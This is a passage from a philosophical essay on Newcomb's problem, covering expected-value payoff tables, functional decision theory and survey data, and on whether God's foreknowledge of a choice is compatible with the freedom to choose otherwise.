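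The fatal version repeats the old taunt with higher stakes. A two-boxer will say that, before anyone chose, the being had settled who would die, just as it had settled who would be rich, so Lewis's reply applies again. Nor does (13) follow from the fact that circular arguments persuade nobody. It is a reasonable rule for trying to convert an opponent, but a person may be entitled to a premise that she cannot defend to someone who rejects it. Horgan's side also relies on a premise for which it has no further argument, that the chooser should ignore worlds she is confident are not actual.

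Two-boxers may not need the forbidden premise. They can argue directly from causation that a person should not pay $1,000 for good news about something she cannot influence. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that people attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either stop explaining it in terms of counterfactuals or accept a theory that is closer to evidential decision theory than it looks. A two-boxer who takes the first option can accept (13) and still take both boxes. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the usual causal dominance principle but still defend two-boxing, by linking rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. John Martin Fischer even claimed that two-boxers can accept the backtracking counterfactuals themselves and keep the dominance argument, but Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's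 problem* that he fails.

*Two-boxing is irrational* gives more support for a similar principle, on which an aim stated with a "would" can justify an act only if it generates another aim that can be stated without one. For example, a man wants only to do better than his business rival would have done, and he believes that the rival would have made a million. This gives him the plain aim of making more than a million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000 but gives him no reason to prefer a deal worth three million to one worth two. The two-boxer's aim of getting more than she would by one-boxing supposedly generates no plain aim that favours her choice. She could reply that she aims to leave with the contents of both boxes. Her opponent would ask why she wants that when she expects one of them to be empty, and they would soon return to their original disagreement.

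Craig also replies that the two-boxer's premises might be false even if they are not circular. He says they must be false, given how cogent Horgan's argument is. But a two-boxer who is more confident about Solomon than about Horgan can instead keep the premises and reject Horgan's argument.

### Ferejohn's table

Craig then tries to strengthen the case by changing the payoff table. John Ferejohn, a political scientist, proposed sorting the states by whether the prediction is correct rather than by what was predicted. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) presented this as a way to make the two principles of choice consistent.

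| | The being predicts correctly | The being predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take B2 alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take B1 and B2 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so neither choice dominates, and Craig turns to expected utility. If the being is right nine times in ten, the expected value is $900,000 for taking B2 alone and $101,000 for taking both boxes. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the being's accuracy is above 0.5005. Both results match those from Nozick's table. Lewis gives a general formula that allows the being to be better at predicting one choice than the other. If *r* is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one, one-boxing has the higher expected value when the average of the two accuracies exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. For example, if the being were right about 60 per cent of one-boxers and 45 per cent of two-boxers,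 one-boxing would be worth $600,000 and two-boxing $551,000.

As the totals do not change, Ferejohn's table can help Craig only by removing the dominance argument. Craig says the table avoids Lewis's objection because what the being predicts "does not enter into the matrix". But the being has still made a prediction. If it predicted B2 alone, taking B2 alone makes it right and taking both makes it wrong. If it predicted both, the reverse holds. Once the prediction is made, the choice settles whether the being was correct, so the states in the table are not causally independent of the act. Nozick's test for using the dominance principle, which Craig accepts, requires that independence. Ferejohn's table fails this test, so its lack of a dominant row is no objection to the dominant row in a table that passes.

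A causal calculation with Ferejohn's states makes the difficulty clearer. Let *q* again be the probability that B2 is full. The prediction would be correct with probability *q* if the chooser took B2 alone, and with probability 1 − *q* if she took both.

- B2 alone: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = *q* × $1,000,000.
- B1 and B2: (1 − *q*) × $1,000 + *q* × $1,001,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

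Taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever the value of *q*, just as it does with Nozick's table. The calculation follows a general constraint that Fusco states. If a person is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, supposing that she performs one of them should not change the state's probability. The totals of $900,000 and $101,000 assume a 0.9 chance of a correct prediction in both rows, but *q* and 1 − *q* cannot both be 0.9. Those totals correctly give what each choice *would* bring only if a different choice would have meant a different prediction, which is what Craig set out to show. By the same relabelling, the son should also choose baseball. With "career matches parentage" and "career does not match" as the states, neither career dominates, and the expected values are still −8 for graduate school and 83 for baseball.

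### Why the predictor is right

Brams held that Ferejohn's table is the right one if the being has no control over whether its predictions are correct, and that Nozick's table applies otherwise. As Craig understands this, a being without control might just be guessing and happen to be right most of the time. He sees nothing in Nozick's story that gives the being control, so he uses Ferejohn's table. He adds that a being with control would prefer to be right and would predict each choice only when the chooser was going to make it, so one box would win on either table.

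However, a predictor's past luck is a poor reason to take one box. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing but agree with two-boxers that past lucky guesses are no guide to the next one. So on Craig's reading, Brams's condition picks out a case in which some committed one-boxers would take both boxes. One-boxing is no easier to defend in his other case, because a being that wants to be right still has to go by its evidence, and two-boxers will say that this evidence would have been the same if the chooser had surprised it.

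Viger and colleagues offer a better reason for backtracking. They assume that the being succeeds because something in the chooser's psychology leads to both the prediction and the choice. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop her swing as soon as the ball has gone, because it has already been hit well or badly. If she plays like this she will hit bad shots, because the end of a swing is not independent of its beginning. In the same way, they argue, a rational person's choice coheres with her earlier states of mind, so a different choice would have meant a different prediction. This is good advice about what sort of person to be before the being makes its prediction, but a two-boxer can accept it and still ask what the chooser loses by taking the extra $1,000 once the boxes are sealed.

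Craig would have trouble borrowing Viger and colleagues' argument. They set supernatural predictors aside and say their assumptions conflict with views on which a free decision is completely independent of earlier events. Craig need not hold such a view. He could say that character makes some choices likely without determining them, but the gene makes scholarship likely in the same way.

Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to causal decision theory, recommends taking one box without backtracking. It is one of the logical decision theories, which treat a choice as the output of a procedure. *Newcomb's Problem*, an Alignment Forum article, explains that this output is a logical fact that affects both the prediction and the choice. If the being predicts by working through the chooser's reasoning, she should want that reasoning to lead to one box. The two theories disagree about Lewis's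 replica. Lewis takes both boxes because he cannot affect the replica, whereas a functional decision theorist chooses as if she were settling what both she and her replica do. She can also send the son to graduate school, since the gene does not work through his reasoning. She therefore has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently, which Craig lacks. Her argument is weaker if the being predicts from an outward sign, such as how many philosophy courses the chooser has taken.

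### Where the dispute stands

Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the chooser sets the probability of her choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the chooser chooses independently of the prediction. Each answer is right in its own game, but nobody can play both at once. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each choice, the prediction and the choice are correlated, so they cannot also be independent unless the chooser is certain to choose one way. The same conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring.

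Wolpert and Benford identify the disagreement well, but they do not settle which game Nozick described. They acknowledge that in the one-boxer's game the choice causally influences the prediction. That is close to Craig's account of God, but Craig admits that it does not fit the being in Nozick's original problem.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2 per cent towards one, according to the slides *Newcomb paradox again*. In 2009 the figures were 31.4 and 21.3 per cent, so the gap had narrowed slightly by 2020. The split was much wider among 48 decision theorists, with 73 per cent for two boxes and 21 per cent for one, according to the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

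*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, an analysis of the 2009 survey, found that most theists with an opinion took one box, while atheists favoured two, though the correlation was only 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among philosophers who favoured the moral argument for God's existence, 22 took one box and 12 took two. Theists may find it natural to picture the predictor as God, so many of them could be answering Craig's version of the question instead of Nozick's, but these figures cannot show whether they are.

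Few decision theorists have used Craig's paper. Viger and colleagues name eight other defenders of one-boxing, including Horgan and Huw Price, but not Craig. *Two-boxing is irrational* does not cite him either, although its main principle resembles his (13).

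## Whether one-boxing shows that foreknown choices are free

Craig ends his paper by writing that the justification of one-boxing seems to ensure "the death of theological fatalism". He holds that taking one box is right when God is the predictor because God would have believed something else if the chooser were going to choose differently. Craig infers that God's past belief does not stop the chooser from choosing differently.

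A person can agree that taking one box is rational without inferring that the choice is free. Bar-Hillel and Margalit favoured taking one box but thought free choice was an illusion. Someone who believes that causes before her birth determine everything she does can still work out which choice would make her rich, as long as she doesn't yet know what she will do. So Craig needs a further argument to show that a rational choice is also free.

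### "Shall not" and "could not"

Suppose the chooser is going to take B2 alone. Craig considers three propositions, which in slightly altered wording are:

- (14) The million is in B2 because I am going to take B2 alone.
- (15) If I were going to take both boxes, the million would not be in B2.
- (16) I am not free to take both boxes.

Craig denies that (16) follows from (14) and (15). He argues that God's foreknowledge shows only that the player *will* not choose otherwise, not that she *could* not. She can't make God's prediction false, but if God is essentially infallible, doing so would require her to both take B2 alone and not take B2 alone, and being unable to do that doesn't make her less free. Craig quotes James Cargile's remark that the player "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

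This is a good answer to the following argument:

1. Necessarily, if God believed that she would take B2 alone, she takes B2 alone.
2. God believed that she would take B2 alone.
3. Therefore, necessarily, she takes B2 alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the necessity in the first premise applies to the whole conditional. For example, it is necessarily true that if Ann is a widow, she once married. If Ann is a widow, it follows that she married, but not that she had to marry.

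The argument from the fixity of the past starts from the premise that God's belief is now necessary, in the sense that nobody has any power over it. The choice follows from the belief, so the choice is supposed to be necessary too. This argument does not make the mistake of inferring "could not" from "shall not", so pointing out the difference between them does not answer it. Craig has to deny either that God's belief is necessary in this sense or that the necessity passes from the belief to the choice.

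### True counterfactuals without power

In *Critical Notice*, a review of Craig's longer book on foreknowledge, Fischer (1992) quotes the line about what the chooser shall not do and argues that it misses the point. Sometimes the facts that show a person did not do something also entail that doing it would have required a different past. Fischer thinks it is at least plausible that in such a case she could not have done it.

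Fischer also accuses Craig of a double standard. Craig complains that the principle that the past is fixed begs the question because it seems to imply fatalism. Fischer replies that this implication is no fault if there are independent reasons to accept the principle. If it were, every deductive argument would beg the question. Yet Craig's Newcomb story assumes that a choice is both foreknown by God and free, which Fischer calls "egregiously question-begging" because it is exactly what the fatalist disputes.

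The charge is fair if Craig means to prove that foreknown choices are free, but it has less force if his aim is more modest. Locke and others had used Newcomb's problem to argue for fatalism. In reply, Craig can describe a God who foreknows a free choice and ask them to find the contradiction. If they can't, the puzzle gives fatalism no new support, though the older argument from the fixity of the past is unaffected.

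Fischer's main objection concerns the relation between counterfactuals and abilities. Suppose Mary stands up, as God believed she would. Craig is committed to two claims about her:

- Mary can refrain from standing up.
- If Mary were to refrain, God would have believed that she would refrain.

The truth of the counterfactual does not show that the person has the ability. Fischer imagines that strong chains hold him to his desk. It may well be true that if he were to leave his office, he would not have been in chains, but this doesn't mean that he can leave. In general, a person can't do something if it requires a condition she has no power to bring about. Fischer thinks a different past may be a condition of this kind.

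Fischer makes the same point in a note about D. Goldstick, a philosopher whose error he says is parallel to Craig's. Discussing determinism, Goldstick imagined an act that results from a person's strongest wish, where the wish results from conditions before the person's birth. Without the wish, the person would not have acted, and Goldstick concluded that the person has a choice about the act. Fischer replies with a scientist who controls someone's brain through a foolproof computer and induces the wish. It can be true that without the wish the victim would have done something else, and even that the scientist would not have exerted control, but the victim still has no power to do otherwise.

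The objection also applies to Craig's propositions. Suppose that whenever God foresees one-boxing, he fills B2 and bolts B1 to the table. If the chooser were going to take both, God would have foreseen it and left B2 empty and B1 loose. So (15) is true, and (14) can be true as well, but as things are she cannot pick up B1. Craig is right that (14) and (15) do not entail (16), but they don't rule it out either.

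### What God's beliefs depend on

Chains, bolts and brain-controlling computers constrain people causally, but God's belief does not cause the chooser to do anything. In *Purtill on Fatalism and Truth*, a reply to the philosopher Richard Purtill, Craig (1990) calls fatalism "simply incoherent" because it posits a mysterious constraint on events that no cause necessitates. This is a serious difficulty for Fischer, who needs God's belief to be an obstacle without being a cause.

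The order of explanation also differs. Fischer stays at his desk because of the chains, and his staying does not explain why they are there. In God's case, the chooser's future choice of B2 alone explains why he believed she would make it.

Merricks (2011), in *Foreknowledge and Freedom*, bases a defence of freedom on this order of explanation. He agrees with Fischer that counterfactual power over a fact is not enough for having a choice about it. His example is a lunch you will eat at noon tomorrow. God will then believe that you are eating lunch, and he will believe it because you are eating. Nobody would infer from this that you have no choice about lunch. You do have a choice about it, and therefore also about what God will believe at noon. Merricks extends this to past beliefs: if a person has a choice about the act on which God's belief depends, she has a choice about the belief.

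Merricks then offers a dilemma about the principle that the past is fixed. Its defenders usually restrict it to "hard" facts, which are only about the past, and exempt "soft" facts, which are partly about something later. For example, it is a hard fact that Bach was born in 1685, but a soft fact that he was born 125 years before Chopin. If God's past belief is a soft fact, the restricted principle does not apply to it. If it is a hard fact, people have a choice about some hard facts and the principle is false.

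Craig could use much of this. In 1987 he already held that the truth of a proposition about the choice depends on the choice, not the reverse. In a note to ‘Nice Soft Facts’ (1989), he says that a past fact is fixed when no future event is its "explanatory condition". This gives him a better reply to Fischer than the counterfactuals alone, because it explains why God's belief is unlike the chains.

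The question of freedom is also separate from the question of which boxes to take. If the predictor is a being who only guesses but cannot guess wrongly, taking one box is right for the same reason as it is with God. But that being did not make its guess *because* of the choice, so the chooser can't use Merricks's defence of her freedom.

Merricks's argument will not persuade a determined fatalist. He reasons that because a person has a choice about the act, she has a choice about God's belief about it. Fischer can reverse the inference and say that because she has no choice about the belief, she has none about the act. The lunch example is persuasive partly because the lunch and the belief are both in the future, whereas Fischer's objection concerns beliefs that God already has. Merricks also accepts that his reply does not help anyone who denies that God's beliefs depend on the world, as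 he thinks the medieval philosopher Anselm may have done. On that view, he says, God's future beliefs would threaten freedom as much as his past ones.

### Whether necessity passes to the choice

Craig's other option is to grant that no one now has power over God's belief, but deny that the chooser therefore has no power over the choice. Purtill had said that people obviously cannot change the consequences of what they cannot change. Craig sides with the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, who rejected this principle. He offers counterexamples from special relativity, backward causation, time travel, precognition and Newcomb's problem. In each, he says, a past event as fixed as God's beliefs implies a future event that is still within someone's power.

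If the chooser is free to take both boxes, the million in B2 is a counterexample to the principle that the necessity of the past transfers to whatever the past implies. The money's presence is an ordinary physical fact about the past, and if an infallible predictor keeps to the rules, it implies that she will take B2 alone. But someone who accepts the principle will deny that she is free to take both, and nothing in the story shows otherwise.

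Craig expects this answer. Purtill had told a conference that one person's proof is another's refutation, and Craig replies that such a stand-off would leave the orthodox theist's position intact. This is reasonable if the theist only wants to keep believing in foreknowledge and freedom, but a stand-off falls well short of refuting fatalism.

The example also conflicts with Craig's own account of fixity. The chooser's future act is an explanatory condition of the million's being in B2, so by his 1989 definition the million's presence there is not a fixed fact, and the example can't show a fixed fact implying an unfixed one. Craig can avoid the inconsistency by considering both possibilities. If the million's presence is not fixed, the fatalist's first premise fails in cases like this, and if someone insists that it is fixed, its necessity does not pass to what it implies. In both cases, though,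 Craig assumes that the chooser could take both boxes.

Craig thinks that theological fatalism adds nothing to logical fatalism, which argues from the past *truth* of statements about the future. He holds that if "God believed that she would take B2 alone" is replaced with "it was true that she would take B2 alone", any successful reply to the second version will also answer the first. Many of his opponents disagree. The past truth of the statement that she would choose B2 seems to be a soft fact, whereas a belief is a state that someone was in yesterday. The presence of the million in the box is an even harder fact about the past, so it is a useful test for any theory of the fixity of the past.

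Kuźniar takes this as a reason to give up the distinction between hard and soft facts. He discusses Plantinga's example of a colony of ants that moved into Paul's garden last Saturday. God wanted the colony to survive and let it move in because he knew that Paul would not mow the grass today. If Paul were going to mow, God would have kept the ants away. Their arrival is as hard a fact as any, yet it depends on what Paul does today, just as the million depends on what the chooser does.

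Kuźniar therefore restricts the fixity of the past to facts that are counterfactually independent of everything later. On his version, nobody can act so that such a past fact would have been different. Whether a fact is independent in this way depends on what the world is like. The ants' arrival would be independent of Paul's mowing in a world without God, but not in a world where God acts on foreknowledge.

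This version of the principle is hard to deny because it is close to being true by definition. If a past fact does not depend on anything later, then it would have been the same whatever anyone did later. Fischer wants a principle that limits what people can do, and he will say that Kuźniar's version no longer does so. Kuźniar avoids Craig's overstatement, however. He says that the dependence of God's beliefs on our acts shows only that foreknowledge is no obstacle to freedom, not that any act is free.

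### Foreknowledge as evidence of determinism

Philosophers of religion have continued to discuss the two puzzles together, as Crisp (1999), in *On divine foreknowledge and Newcomb's paradox*, did in the journal *Philosophia Christi*. A more recent challenge to Craig comes from someone who shares his main complaint about fatalism. Todd, in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, presents three claims that cannot all be true:

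1. The foreknowledge argument shows that foreknowledge is incompatible with the freedom to do otherwise.
2. An infallible being could know what people will do even where no causes determine it.
3. Nothing can take away the freedom to do otherwise except by way of causes.

Pike and Fischer accept the first two claims and reject the third. Craig accepts the last two and rejects the first. Todd accepts the first and third, and concludes that God could infallibly foreknow an act only if earlier causes determined it.

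Todd agrees with Craig that a past belief cannot place a "metaphysical force field" around a person. If someone asks how God's belief prevents Jones from standing, Fischer can answer only that if Jones stood, the belief would have to have been different. That would be a strange explanation even of how chains hold people down, since chains exert force. But Todd also finds the argument from the fixity of the past convincing. He concludes that foreknowledge must come with something else that makes people unfree, and that the best candidate is causal determination. Foreknowledge is then evidence that a person is unfree, but it doesn't make her unfree, much as a textbook is evidence of hydrogen's atomic number but doesn't make the number what it is.

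Todd finds the third claim the most plausible and the second the least. He says that if he came to accept the second, he would side with Craig against Fischer. He therefore disagrees with Craig about whether an infallible being could know an undetermined choice, though he admits that he cannot show this to be impossible. Newcomb's problem does not help Craig here, because Craig assumes in his version that the being has such knowledge.

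The right choice of boxes would be the same if Todd were correct. God would still be essentially infallible, so a chooser who took only B2 would still get the million, but the chooser would be unable to do otherwise.

### Trying to defy the prediction

It is easier to believe that a foreknown choice is free when the chooser does not know what God foresaw. If B2 is transparent, she can see what he predicted. Craig's 1987 answer is that the million she sees would turn out to be unreal if she took both boxes. This leaves her free to take both, but it makes her eyesight unreliable. A simpler answer is that she would have seen an empty box if she were going to take both. Neither answer works for a chooser who has decided to do the opposite of whatever God predicted.

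| God's prediction | What she sees in B2 | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 alone | The million | Takes both | God is wrong |
| Both boxes | Nothing | Takes B2 alone | God is wrong |

No prediction would be correct, so if God is infallible and follows the rules, the chooser cannot both see the contents correctly and carry out her plan.

A listener put a similar case to Craig on his podcast, in Reasonable Faith's *Objections to Belief in God (part 2)* (2010). A person asks an omniscient being which number she will write down, so that she can add one to the answer and write that instead. The listener suggested that God might cause her hand to write the number he had foretold. Craig called this response "very good" and added two other possibilities. She might mishear "seven" as "six" and so write seven. Or she might try to write seven after the being has foretold six, but stumble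 and scrawl a six. Craig concludes that she can't falsify the prediction but is still free, and that his opponents confuse "won't" with "can't".

If she mishears, she still writes the number she meant to, so she lacks some information but still controls her hand. If her hand slips, the prediction comes true, but she writes six by accident, not freely. If God moves her hand, he forces the prediction to come true. Even a God who only stood ready to move it would be a problem for Craig. Todd allows that conditions might remove an ability if they *would* be among the causes of what a person did were she about to act otherwise. God's readiness to intervene would be such a condition, so the constraint on her would no longer be mysterious.

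Craig could borrow a better answer from Todd's distinction between basic and complex acts. Nobody can be in two monogamous relationships at once, but this does not stop anyone from trying. In the same way, nobody can write a number other than the one she has correctly heard an infallible being announce, though she may be able to write each of the numbers. If she were going to defy the announcement, God would not have made it, so the limit is on what God can tell a contrary person, not on what she can write. But that conditional is another backtracking counterfactual, and Fischer would ask whether she still has the power to write eight once God has said seven.
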